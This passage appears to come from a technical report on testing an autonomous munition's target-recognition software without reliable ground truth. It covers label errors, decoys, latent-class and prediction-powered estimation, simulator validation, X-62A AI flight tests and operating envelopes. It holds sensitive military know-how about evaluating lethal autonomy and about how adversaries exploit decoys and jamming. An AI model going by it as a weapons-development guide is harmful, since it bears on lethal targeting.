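The team would measure 86% accuracy for software that is right 95% of the time. In about two-thirds of the apparent errors, the software would be right and the label would be wrong.

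If the team knows that the labels are 90% accurate, it can reverse the calculation and recover the software's 95% accuracy. This stops working when the software and the analysts tend to get the same pictures wrong. If half of the software's mistakes fall on pictures that the analysts also got wrong, agreement rises to 90%, and the same correction gives an accuracy of 100%. A good decoy can cause this kind of overlap, because the software and the analyst both label it a tank and their answers agree even though both are wrong.

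Using such labels to choose between systems is also risky. A perfect recogniser would score 90% against these analysts' labels, while one that had learned to reproduce all their mistakes would score 100% despite being only 90% accurate. A ministry that bought the higher-scoring system would choose the less accurate one.

A panel of experts can be more accurate than one analyst. If three analysts are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. Now suppose each is still right 90% of the time, but 5% of the pictures show decoys that fool everyone and only the remaining errors are independent. The majority is then right only 94.2% of the time, and no panel of any size can exceed 95%. These shared errors are harder to notice because they make the labels look better on the usual check of quality, which is how often two analysts agree. Two analysts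 agree on about 91% of pictures when they fall for the same decoys, compared with 82% when all their errors are independent.

People can also be poor at checking a machine's answers. Barr and colleagues describe a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that a tool had inferred about how a program behaves. Analysts should therefore label pictures before they see how the munition classified them, even if this is slower.

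Human performance can provide a passing standard as well as reference answers. The Department of Defense recommends setting baselines from the proficiency standards that human operators already have to meet, and requiring an autonomous system to match or exceed them. It also recommends certifying systems task by task, much as it certifies people. This helps testers decide how good is good enough, but they still need correct answers against which to score both the operators and the system.

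The department acknowledges that the method assumes relevant human standards exist, which they may not. It adds that some standards are subjective, so experts have to interpret them and may do so inconsistently, and that standards may be hard to adapt to new kinds of capability. No soldier has the job of circling over 100 square kilometres and attacking within seconds of seeing a vehicle, so the munition's testers would have to invent a comparison. They would also have to choose between a rested crew on a training range and one that has been awake for 30 hours under fire, and that choice could easily decide whether the munition passes.

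Human crews and autonomous munitions can have the same error rate but pose different risks. If 40 crews each have a 5% chance of mistaking a certain kind of bus for a target, and they err independently, about two will make that mistake. Forty munitions with the same error rate and identical software may all attack a bus of that kind, or none may, depending on the particular bus.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

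If three independent judges label the same pictures, their pattern of agreement reveals how accurate each of them is, even though nobody knows what the pictures show. Suppose that the judges are the munition's software and two analysts, with accuracies a, b and c. The software and the first analyst agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Rearranging gives a simpler form:

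2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Each of the three pairs has an equation like this one. Let S<sub>ab</sub> stand for the left-hand side for the pair a and b, and so on. Multiplying two of the equations and dividing by the third leaves only the software's accuracy:

(2a − 1)² = S<sub>ab</sub> × S<sub>ac</sub> / S<sub>bc</sub>

If the software agrees with each analyst on 86% of pictures, and the analysts agree with each other on 82%, the right-hand side is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64 = 0.81. So 2a − 1 is 0.9, and the software is 95% accurate.

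This version assumes that each judge is equally good with targets and with other vehicles. Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979 that estimates a separate error rate for each judge on each kind of object. It starts with a guess about what each picture shows, such as the majority vote, and works out how often each judge would be wrong if the guesses were correct. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the judges who seem more reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because nobody observes the true class of each picture.

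Whether such a model has a unique answer depends partly on whether the data provide at least as many independent numbers as the model has unknowns. Three judges who each say "target" or "no target" can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: two error rates for each judge and the share of pictures that show a target. With two judges, the data provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so many different solutions fit equally well.

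Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two judges can be enough to estimate error rates if both judge two populations. The team might have the software and one analyst label pictures from a border area where armoured vehicles are common and a farming district where they are rare. Each area supplies three numbers, and the six together match the six unknowns, which are four error rates and the share of targets in each area. The method works only if the shares differ and the error rates are the same in both places. The second condition looks doubtful for the munition, since a farming district has tractors and a border area may have decoys.

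All of these models need the judges to be right more often than wrong, because swapping every "target" for "no target" would otherwise fit the data just as well. They also assume that, among pictures with the same true content, one judge's error makes another's no more likely. A good decoy breaks this assumption. Suppose again that 5% of the pictures show decoys that fool everyone. The software is right about all the others, while the analysts make enough independent mistakes on them to lower their overall accuracy to 90%. Even if the judges labelled ten million pictures, the formula would put the software's accuracy at 99.98%, when it is really 95%.

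With a fourth judge, there are 15 independent numbers and nine unknowns, and the team can use the surplus to look for some kinds of dependence between judges, such as two analysts who trained together. The team still cannot detect an error that all four judges make, because the record is the same whether the object they all called a tank was a tank or a decoy.

### Unlabelled pictures from somewhere new

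Armies can often collect pictures of a place long before they can find out what is in them. Drones and satellites might supply thousands from the region where the munition is likely to be used, none reliably labeled. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate a model's accuracy in a new setting from unlabeled pictures like these.

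Average Thresholded Confidence is a method that uses the confidence score the recognition software gives with each answer. Suppose a munition's software correctly identifies 920 of 1,000 labelled pictures from the test range. The team finds the confidence level below which exactly 80 of these pictures fall, to match the 80 errors. It then runs the software on 1,000 unlabelled pictures from the new region. If 230 fall below the same level, the method predicts 230 errors, or an accuracy of 77%. The 80 low-confidence pictures don't have to be the ones the software got wrong, because only the totals need to match.

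This often works well. On a collection of satellite images whose conditions had shifted since training, the estimates were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 12.8 for averaging the software's confidence. The method did much worse when the new pictures showed unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, with average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points across four tests. New variants of a vehicle and new styles of camouflage are unfamiliar subtypes, so the munition's testers should probably expect errors in that range. A decoy could be worse still, because the method counts it as a correct answer if it looks enough like a tank to receive a high confidence score.

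Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled data and unlimited unlabelled pictures from the new setting, a team can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there only if the team's assumptions determine how the true labels in that setting depend on the pictures.

An invented example shows how the ambiguity arises. On the test range, half of the vehicles are targets. Nine in ten targets have a hot engine, as do three in ten of the other vehicles, and the munition calls every hot vehicle a target. It is right 80% of the time. In the new region, only 42% of vehicles are hot, compared with 60% on the range. The team could explain this in at least three ways:

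- There are fewer targets in the region, 20% instead of 50%, but each kind of vehicle looks the same as before. The munition is then right 74% of the time.
- The mix of hot and cold vehicles has changed, but a hot vehicle is still a target three times in four and a cold one is still harmless seven times in eight. The munition is right about 82% of the time.
- The enemy has withdrawn its tanks and left heated decoys. Every hot vehicle is a decoy and every cold one is civilian, so the munition is right only 58% of the time.

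The unlabelled pictures would be identical in all three cases. Statisticians call the first explanation label shift and the second covariate shift, and they can estimate accuracy under either, but only if they know which one applies. An engineer working on a civilian system may have good reasons to prefer one explanation, but in a war the enemy partly controls which is true and benefits if the testers choose wrongly.

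### A few true labels

A small number of reliable labels can replace many of these assumptions. Suppose the munition's software classifies 10,000 vehicles in a friendly country, and analysts label all of them from the pictures. Inspectors then visit 300 of the vehicles, chosen at random, to establish what each one is. The team could estimate the software's accuracy from the inspectors' findings alone. If the software is 95% accurate, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

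Prediction-powered inference uses both sets of labels. It scores the software on all 10,000 pictures using the analysts' labels, then uses the 300 inspected vehicles to estimate how far that score is from the truth, and adds the difference as a correction. If the analysts' labels are 99% accurate, with errors independent of the software's, the first score averages 94.1% and the correction 0.9 points. The margin of error shrinks from 2.5 points to about 1.2. Reaching that margin with inspections alone would take about 1,200 vehicles.

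If the analysts' labels are only 90% accurate, the basic method's correction becomes so uncertain that the margin of error grows to about 3.5 points, and the team would have done better to ignore the labels. A refinement avoids this by giving the labels less weight when they are less informative. In this example, it would reduce the number of inspections needed by about a quarter.

Unlike latent-class models, this method works even if the analysts and the software share errors. If both mistake the same decoys for real vehicles, the inspectors will find some of those decoys and the correction will account for them. But the inspected cases must be a random sample of the cases the team wants to know about. During a war, inspectors can only reach ground that their own side holds, and the wrecks there may be quite different from those behind enemy lines. A random sample can also miss rare cases.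 If one vehicle in 200 is an excellent decoy, there is about a 22% chance that a sample of 300 vehicles includes none.

### Choosing among the methods

These methods work better together than alone. A team could begin with the obvious failures and the metamorphic checks, which take little effort, and then use disagreements between systems to decide which pictures an analyst should examine. It would need to keep its random inspections separate from that search. Vehicles picked because two recognisers disagreed about them are useful for finding faults, but they are not a random sample, and treating them as one would bias the correction.

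| Method | What it can detect | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious failures | Crashes, hangs, flying outside the box | Rules that hold in every situation | Passes a smooth attack on the wrong vehicle |
| Metamorphic testing | Answers that contradict each other | Changes with a known effect on the right answer | Passes consistent mistakes, including those about decoys |
| Differential testing | Mistakes that only one system makes | A second system that errs differently | Passes shared mistakes |
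| Expert labels and panels | Mistakes that people can see in the picture | Skilled analysts who label before seeing the output | Penalises software that is better than the analysts and rewards copying them |
| Human baseline | Performance below that of trained operators | A comparable human task and a way to score both | The comparison may be irrelevant, and average rates hide identical failures across a force |
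| Latent-class models | The error rate of each judge | Three independent judges, or two judges and two suitable populations | Treats an error that everybody makes as the truth |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | A fall in accuracy in a new setting | Labelled pictures from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new | Large errors on new subtypes, and counts convincing decoys as correct answers |
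| Prediction-powered inference | The true accuracy, with a margin of error | A random sample of cases with reliable labels | The sample may be unrepresentative or too small to include rare cases |

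## Can simulation, synthetic data or combat recordings stand in for the missing data?

A simulator can draw 300,000 vehicles overnight, whereas sending inspectors to 300 real ones could take weeks. Each picture comes with a correct label because the program put the vehicle there. The munition's testers could place a tank under a tree at dusk, park a bus beside it, add smoke, and then run the scene again with the sun two degrees lower. Developers of air-combat software rely on simulators partly because real flight data are scarce, expensive and often classified, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026).

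But the labels describe only the simulated world. Whether the munition would recognise the same tank through real smoke depends on whether simulated smoke blocks infrared light the way real smoke does, and somebody has to measure real smoke to find out. A simulator therefore needs its own reference data. Engineers can measure smoke, lenses and wind in peacetime, but the simulator's programmers largely have to guess the enemy's decoys and tactics.

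### Approving a simulator

The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) splits the approval of a simulator into three parts. Verification and validation work much as they do for a weapon, except that validation compares the model with the real system or scene. Accreditation is an official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose. The guidebook passes on a nine-step process from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which for the munition might go like this:

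1. State what the simulator is for, such as estimating how well the munition recognises one type of vehicle in daylight.
2. Choose what to measure, such as the share of vehicles it recognises.
3. List the conditions likely to affect the result, such as haze and sun angle.
4. Decide how far simulated and real results may differ.
5. Work out how many real flights it will take to tell.
6. Predict a flight in the simulator, fly it, correct the simulator, and repeat.
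7. Check that the final version still matches the intended design.
8. Compare its results with real flights.
9. Decide whether it is good enough for the stated use.

The rules for operational tests are stricter. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids validating a simulator with data used to build or adjust it. Flights used to correct the simulator in step 6 therefore can't count again in step 8, so the team has to fly more. A simulator also needs a new accreditation for each new use. For example, an accredited simulator of the munition's flight path would need a new accreditation before the team could use it to score image recognition.

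In step 8, testers commonly assume that the simulator matches reality and reject it only if the data show a statistically significant difference. When real flights are few, the data seldom do, even if the simulator is poor. Suppose the simulated munition recognises 95% of target vehicles and the real one only 85%. In 20 real passes, the team would need to see at least four misses to reject the simulator at the usual 5% level, so it would fail to reject the simulator about two-thirds of the time. With many thousands of passes, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. It makes more sense to fly enough passes to measure the real rate to within a stated margin. For a margin of five percentage points, that takes about 140 passes if the rate is near 90%.

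The manual suggests several substitutes when the team has no real measurements for some conditions. Testers can validate each part of the model separately, in a laboratory if necessary, and then validate the connections between parts. They can use physical laws to extend results from conditions they have measured to conditions they haven't. They can also compare the simulator with a more detailed one, check how its results change when they vary the inputs, or ask experts to review it.

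These substitutes differ a lot in value. Radio waves obey the same laws over enemy territory as over a test range, so physics is a good basis for predicting what a jammer of known power will do, but not how much power the enemy will use. Two simulators may share a wrong assumption, much as Knight and Leveson's student programmers did. Parts that pass separately may still fail together, which is presumably why DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, puts more weight on the integrated model than on each component. According to the manual, a lack of real data may sometimes rule out accreditation.

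Running the simulator more often doesn't make up for missing data. The guidebook separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more runs, from knowledge uncertainty, which shrinks only with new information. Its example of knowledge uncertainty is a foreign weapon about which there is little intelligence. If a simulated jammer has the wrong power, more runs would make the result more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

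### Measured gaps between simulated and real pictures

*The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the gap can be. The researchers work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and the Dutch defence ministry paid for part of the study. They used cars and trucks instead of military vehicles because they could get real and simulated versions of the same scenes.

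One test used a copy of a road junction in Eindhoven, built in a game engine. Two sizes of the same object detector were run on 60 labelled real pictures and 1,000 simulated ones for each of four conditions. The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the detector identifies a vehicle correctly and puts its box in roughly the right place.

| Condition | Large detector, real | Large detector, simulated | Small detector, real | Small detector, simulated |
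|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Daylight, rain | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Night | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Night, rain | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

In the real pictures, darkness alone hardly affected the large detector, but rain at night lowered its score a lot. In the simulated pictures, darkness lowered the score and rain made no further difference. A tester with only the simulator would have blamed darkness and missed the effect of rain. The large detector's simulated and real scores nearly matched on rainy nights, but this looks like a coincidence, and a team that had checked only that condition might have trusted the simulator everywhere. Fokkinga and colleagues note that their simulated pictures looked realistic to the human eye.

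Their second test used driving scenes from Karlsruhe that other researchers had cloned frame by frame in a simulator. The simulator did better this time, since both detectors scored highest on the same forest road and lowest on the same urban road with both the real pictures and the clones. On a crowded street, though, the large detector scored 0.75 on the real pictures and 0.63 on the clones.

Some of that gap probably came from the labels. People had overlooked many half-hidden cars in the real pictures, so when the detector found those cars, it was marked wrong. The simulator had labelled even cars that a person could barely see, and the detector was penalised for missing them. Simulated and real pictures can therefore hold a detector to different standards, even when the simulator's labels are perfectly correct.

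Fokkinga and colleagues also looked for a way to check a simulator without labelled real pictures. For example, they compared how the detector's confidence changed with distance in real and simulated scenes. They found differences, but couldn't determine from them whether to trust the simulated score. They concluded that nobody has yet found a method that works without real data.

A modest number of real flights can still make a simulator much more useful, provided the simulated munition tends to fail on the same flights as the real one. Prediction-powered inference, which uses a few reliable labels to correct many less reliable ones, works here too. Suppose the team runs 10,000 simulated engagements and 100 real flights, and re-creates each real flight in the simulator. The munition fails 12% of the time in reality and 10% of the time in simulation. If the simulator reproduces nine of every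 12 real failures, the margin of error on the real failure rate shrinks from about 6.4 percentage points to 3.9, about what 260 real flights would give without the simulator. If it reproduces only three of every 12, the margin grows to nearly eight points, even though the simulator's overall failure rate is the same.

### The X-62A: from simulator to fighter jet

The US Air Force Test Pilot School tries out experimental flight software on the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put learned controllers into the aircraft through its Air Combat Evolution programme. The programme began in simulation, where AI agents flying F-16s won five out of five dogfights against human opposition. But Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that developers hadn't yet trained those agents to follow safety rules, including the ones that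 keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

Agents first flew the real jet in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights that month, all against simulated opponents. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives an example. Its agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot, and the test pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and its flying improved. Shield AI's benchmarks included killing the opponent in more than 90% of offensive matches and being shot down in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. An agent could meet both benchmarks in a simulator and still fly in a way that alarms the pilots on board.

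In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 and came within 2,000 feet of it. By then, according to Edwards Air Force Base, the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (Hatch, 2023) reports that the team could fly an updated agent in as little as 14 hours, and officials told Defense News that they sometimes uploaded software while the jet was in the air.

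That pace is excellent for finding and fixing faults, but it produces very little statistical evidence about any one version. Even 21 failure-free flights by an unchanged agent would rule out only failure rates above about 13% per flight.

The flights show that a test team can try an unproven agent safely. Two pilots sat in the cockpit, and an older safety system monitored more than 200 limits and could disconnect the agent. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the agents were "completely unproven robots" but that this protection kept every flight in the low-risk category. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the Pentagon said the work was being done before formal verification methods for such software exist. Officials declined to say how often the agents beat the human pilot.

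The tests also left out most of what the munition would have to do. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A tests did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. They showed that the agents could manoeuvre, but not whether they could tell if a blurred shape was a target.

A later project, Have Remy, focused on the move from simulator to aircraft. In 2025 Lockheed Martin and students at the school trained agents to evade missiles in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. James Wang, a flight test engineer who took part, told Aerospace America that if the variations are wide enough, real flight should fall somewhere among them. At least five agents then flew about half a dozen live flights. They mostly behaved as expected, though one turned left by banking right and pushing, which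 made the crew float out of their seats.

The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and describes software that monitored how well the agents reproduced their simulated performance in flight. Participants stressed that they were testing this transfer, not whether the agents escaped. The project is good evidence for the aircraft model, but it didn't test the missile model because the missiles were still simulated. The Air Force has since ordered a radar for the jet, which should allow sensing to be tested too.

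Simulations can also differ from real flight in ways unrelated to aerodynamics. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small interceptor whose controller was trained on 40 to 50 updates per second but received only 10 to 20 from the equipment used in early flights. The simulator also ended each run when the interceptor reached its target. In real flight, the interceptor flew through its virtual target and then manoeuvred violently to find it again. The munition's testers would want to know what their weapon does in the seconds after it abandons an attack, which they can't learn from a simulator that stops at that point.

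### Searching for failures automatically

Fokkinga and colleagues see more promise in using simulators to find the conditions in which a detector struggles, so that testers can then collect real data there. A computer can do much of this searching. For the munition, a genetic search, which borrows its method from natural selection, might work as follows:

1. Generate 200 random scenes with different light, haze, camouflage and traffic, and run the munition in each.
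2. Score how close each run came to a failure, for example how near the munition came to the confidence level at which it would attack a bus.
3. Keep the 40 worst runs, mix their settings, and make small random changes to produce 200 new scenes.
4. Repeat for 50 generations, or 10,000 runs in all.

The search depends mostly on the score, because a plain pass or fail doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to a failure. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable score, though it uses the score to judge robots and not to search. Each safety rule is written as a formula that gives a positive number when the robot keeps the rule and a negative number when the robot breaks it. The size of the number shows by how wide a margin the robot kept or broke the rule.

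Hickey and Vlahopoulos, in *Unsupervised testing of autonomy software*, used a genetic search to test a simulated Army convoy in which a driverless vehicle follows a leader. The search varied the timing and size of faults in satellite positioning. It rewarded both severity and variety, so that it wouldn't keep finding the same failure. It found many more failure-causing conditions than random changes did, and some of them involved only small position errors.

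Adaptive stress testing builds up a failure one step at a time. A learning algorithm chooses a disturbance at each moment of the run, such as a gust of wind or a lost signal, and tries to maximise a reward:

reward = bonus if the munition fails + sum of log(probability of each disturbance)

The logarithm of a probability is negative, and less likely disturbances get bigger penalties. If the disturbances are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add up, so the failure with the best score is also the most probable one the search has found. This steers the search away from absurd cases, such as a munition that fails after 12 freak gusts in a row.

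These searches find failures without showing how often they would happen. Importance sampling can estimate that. Testers make dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then give each failure a weight to correct for it:

weight = real probability of the scene / probability of the scene in the test

Suppose again that the munition always attacks the wrong vehicle in fresh snow under low sun, and that these conditions occur in one engagement in 1,000. In 10,000 ordinary simulated runs, the team would see about ten failures, and its estimate of the failure rate would typically be off by about a third. If the team puts snow and low sun into half of the runs, it sees about 5,000 failures, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The weights add up to 10, and dividing by 10,000 runs gives the correct rate of 0.1%, with a typical error of 1%. But the team has to know how often those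 conditions occur in real engagements. If the enemy learns of the fault and makes one attack in ten in those conditions, the real failure rate is 10%, a hundred times the estimate.

A failure that a search finds is valuable because the team can check it by setting up the same scene on a range. If the real munition fails there too, the fault exists, however strange the method that found it. Sometimes the fault will turn out to be in the simulator, as was probably true of much of the night-time weakness in Eindhoven, and the team will have lost only a few flights.

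A search that finds no fault is much weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. If a fault appears in only one in a million possible scenes, and neighbouring scenes give no hint of it, a search of 10,000 runs has about a 1% chance of hitting it. The search also can't vary anything the simulator leaves out, such as a decoy nobody has thought of. Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang argue in *AutonomyLens* (2026) that standard driving simulators suit roads with clear rules, and that existing tools represent open, unstructured settings poorly. They also list as an open problem how much searching is enough to support a claim of safety.

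### Combat recordings

Combat footage contains real smoke and camouflage. The Pentagon's simulation manual includes combat among the sources of live data for checking a simulator. Ukraine is currently the most important source of such footage. It has filmed its war with Russia from drones since 2022 and shares recordings with allies for training and testing AI.

The labels on combat recordings are a weak point. A drone that attacks by crashing into its target usually stops filming on impact, so the record of what it hit comes from its crew or another drone overhead. A crew that mistakes a decoy for a tank will probably label it a tank.

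The recordings that survive are also unlikely to be a fair sample. Suppose half of all flights are over lightly defended ground, where the munition's software would recognise 90% of targets, and half are over heavily defended ground, where the enemy hides its vehicles better and the software would recognise only 60%. The true average is 75%. If jamming and losses mean that usable video comes back from 90% of the easy flights but only 20% of the hard ones, the software will score about 85% on the archive. Collecting more footage in the same way won't correct this. The archive may also contain little footage of things crews saw and chose not to attack, including civilian vehicles, which testers need to measure wrongful attacks.

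Recordings are better for testing perception than for testing decisions. If the munition would have turned left where the human pilot turned right, the video doesn't show what the munition would have encountered. A team can avoid this problem by rebuilding the recorded scene in a simulator, as researchers did with the Karlsruhe streets, but then it has to validate the simulator. Validating simulators may be one of the best uses of combat footage, since testers can compare their simulated smoke and damage with real smoke and damage.

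The recordings also go out of date. Both sides in Ukraine have changed how their vehicles look, for example by welding cages over tanks to protect them from drones. Suppose that each month 8% of the vehicles that still match the recordings change enough to stop matching them. After a year, only 37% would still match. Software that recognises 95% of the familiar vehicles and 60% of the altered ones would then recognise about 73% of all vehicles, but it would still score 95% when tested on the old recordings.

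Testers can measure this decline if the recordings carry reliable dates. They train the software only on footage up to March, for example, and then score it separately on April, May and each later month. The drop from month to month roughly indicates how often the munition will need new data. This estimate works for gradual change in the same war, but a new decoy could make it useless within a week, and footage of Ukrainian fields may be of little help to an army that expects to fight in a jungle.

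## How is the operating envelope defined and enforced?

A munition's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which it may be used. An army that has tested a munition mostly over dry, open fields can still make an honest claim about it, provided it limits the claim to those conditions. These limits reduce testing, because nobody has to show that the munition works in a jungle if nobody may use it there. But someone has to choose the limits, and there must be a way to enforce them.

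### From aircraft to driverless cars

An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads in which it can fly safely. These limits depend on one another. For example, a wing stalls, or loses lift, at a higher speed in a hard turn than in level flight:

stall speed in a turn = stall speed in level flight × √n

Here n is the load on the wing as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. An aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight stalls at 200 knots in a turn where n is 4. The pilot can read both speed and load from instruments.

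Test pilots widen a new aircraft's envelope by flying slightly faster at each step, while engineers measure how quickly vibrations in the wings die away. If the vibrations last longer at each step, the engineers can stop the test before the aircraft reaches a speed at which the vibrations would grow and break the wing.

The equivalent for a driverless car is its operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International, an association of engineers, uses the term in J3016, which sorts driving automation into six levels. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry that reproduces the SAE definition, describes an ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system. These may include limits on place, time of day, surroundings and traffic. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the equivalent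 ISO text, gives the example of a system that drives itself only within a specified city centre.

ISO 34503 (2023) provides a format for writing an ODD. It divides the conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environment (such as weather and light) and moving things (other road users and the car itself). The format also allows conditional statements for limits that interact. The munition's makers could use one to rule out snow under low sun while allowing each on its own. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that a complex ODD needs more general descriptions than the tree-like lists of conditions that car makers often use to choose tests.

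ISO distinguishes a car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to operate in, from the conditions in the place where people will use it and the conditions around it at a given moment. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything a car may encounter. Under guidance from the University of York, a car maker must therefore demonstrate that the car can drive safely within its ODD, detect when those conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. If the maker can't demonstrate enough safety, it may have to narrow the ODD.

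Regulators have adopted much of this approach. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, the manufacturer chooses the operating limits, and the car must recognise them, anticipate leaving them, and stop in the safest possible place when it reaches them. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum has adopted the first global rules for such vehicles. The draft of those rules required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain (ODD), according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

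### An envelope for the munition

The munition's makers might write an envelope like this one, with illustrative numbers:

| Condition | Limit | Who controls it | Can the munition sense it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The 10 km by 10 km box | User | Yes, if it knows its position |
| Time | 40 minutes from launch | User | Yes, with a clock |
| Terrain | Open farmland without towns | User, by choosing the box, though shelling can change it | Mostly from maps, which may be out of date |
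| Light | Sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon | Nature | Yes, from the time and its position |
| Weather | Visibility of at least 3 km, no snow on the ground | Nature, though the enemy can make smoke | Partly |
| Clutter | At most 200 civilian vehicles in the box | Civilians, and the enemy if it drives among them | Only with its recognition software |
| Navigation signal | Position error below 30 metres | Enemy | It can detect a lost signal but may not notice a false one |
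| Target type | One type of armoured vehicle, without added armour or camouflage | Enemy | Only with its recognition software |
| Deception | No decoys | Enemy | No |

Each numerical limit in the envelope needs evidence and a margin for error. The Department of Defense recommends automated boundary searches, in which a program looks for conditions where a simulated system's performance changes quickly, so testers know where to concentrate real tests. For example, a search might find that recognition becomes much worse when visibility falls below 2.4 km. If the munition can overestimate visibility by as much as 25%, its estimate must be at least 3 km to guarantee a true visibility of 2.4 km.

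This only works if the simulator is representative enough, as the guidebook acknowledges. The simulated Eindhoven junction exaggerated the effect of darkness and hid the effect of rain, so it would have put both limits in the wrong places. ISO also recommends testing outside the limits, to make sure nobody can misuse the system there. For the munition, this would include trying to launch it at night.

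### Why the envelope can be empty in a war

The European rules list conditions that a car must recognise, including rain, fog, light, lane markings and road type. Engineers can build sensors for all of these, and hardly anyone changes them to make a car crash. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) lists three factors that set military robots apart from other robots, one of which is an opponent who explicitly aims to disrupt and defeat the operation.

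Such an opponent can greatly reduce the time in which a munition is usable. Suppose the light is good enough for 40% of the hours in a month and the weather for 60%. If the two are unrelated, both limits are met for 24% of the hours. Suppose also that the enemy can jam satellite navigation for a quarter of the time. If it chose those hours at random, the munition would still be usable for 18% of the month. If it jammed whenever the light and weather were both good enough, the munition would never be usable. The enemy could also move its vehicles only at night, when the munition's owners may not use it.

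The makers could widen the envelope to include jamming, but they would then need evidence that the munition works against jammers whose wartime settings they don't know. They therefore have to choose between an envelope that may rarely apply and one that they can't fully test.

Conditions that nobody thought to list cause a similar difficulty. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machinery, describes two ways to interpret an ODD written in the ASAM OpenODD format. Restrictive mode treats any unlisted condition as outside the ODD, while permissive mode treats it as inside. Restrictive mode is probably practical for a driverless taxi on mapped streets. Over a battlefield, with its craters, burning vehicles and home-made armour, it could put the munition outside its envelope most of the time. Permissive mode would avoid this, but the envelope would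 then include conditions in which nobody has tested the munition.

Even when the envelope isn't empty, it may be impossible to enforce. To count civilian vehicles or detect extra armour, the munition has to use the same recognition software whose errors the limits are supposed to contain. The limit on decoys is even harder to enforce, because it is needed only when the munition can't reliably recognise them.

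Commanders can check some conditions before launching the munition. They might send a reconnaissance drone to count the traffic and launch only if the road is quiet. But the traffic may change before the munition arrives. If it changes at random moments, once every five hours on average, the chance of a change is about 12% during a 40-minute flight and 3% during a ten-minute one. Short flights and small operating areas therefore reduce the risk from conditions the munition can't sense, unless the enemy waits for the drone to leave before moving.

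An envelope can also depend on what the system is about to do. *SecODD* (2026) adapts the ODD to software that defends computer networks. Its ODD includes the permitted responses as well as the assets, times and data involved. The software might be allowed to raise an alarm in circumstances where it may not disconnect a machine. Similarly, the munition could search in haze but attack only in clear air. *SecODD* also lets circumstances temporarily widen the envelope, for example when there are strong signs of ransomware and recent evidence that the system is intact. This seems riskier for a weapon, because an enemy who can fake those circumstances can widen the envelope.

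Some weapons are much easier to limit. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles can require a certain speed, height and direction before it fires, and its radar can measure all three. Few civilian objects fly just above the waves towards a warship at 300 metres per second. A missile that slowed down to avoid triggering the gun would give the crew more time to respond.

### Approving one task at a time

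A ministry doesn't have to approve the whole envelope at once. In task-based certification, as the Department of Defense describes it, testers divide a mission into tasks and smaller subtasks. They build realistic scenarios for each, choose measures such as accuracy, safety and time taken, and approve the tasks for which there is enough evidence. The system can then enter limited service while work continues on the rest. The munition's stages might be:

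1. Fly to the box and stay inside it, without a warhead.
2. Search for vehicles in clear daylight and report them.
3. Attack parked vehicles in clear daylight where there are no civilians.
4. Do the same in haze, then at dusk, then under jamming.
5. Attack where there is civilian traffic.

An army could use the munition for reconnaissance after the second stage and collect pictures for the later stages. This is probably the method's greatest attraction when test data are scarce.

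The guidebook lists several drawbacks of the method. Realistic scenarios and good measures take a long time to develop, and the work can require considerable simulation, test facilities and expert staff. The method also assumes that the system will gain abilities over time, which some applications don't need. Finally, judgements of complex decisions are partly subjective. This is likely to be worst in the munition's fifth stage, where experienced officers may disagree about whether it should attack at all.

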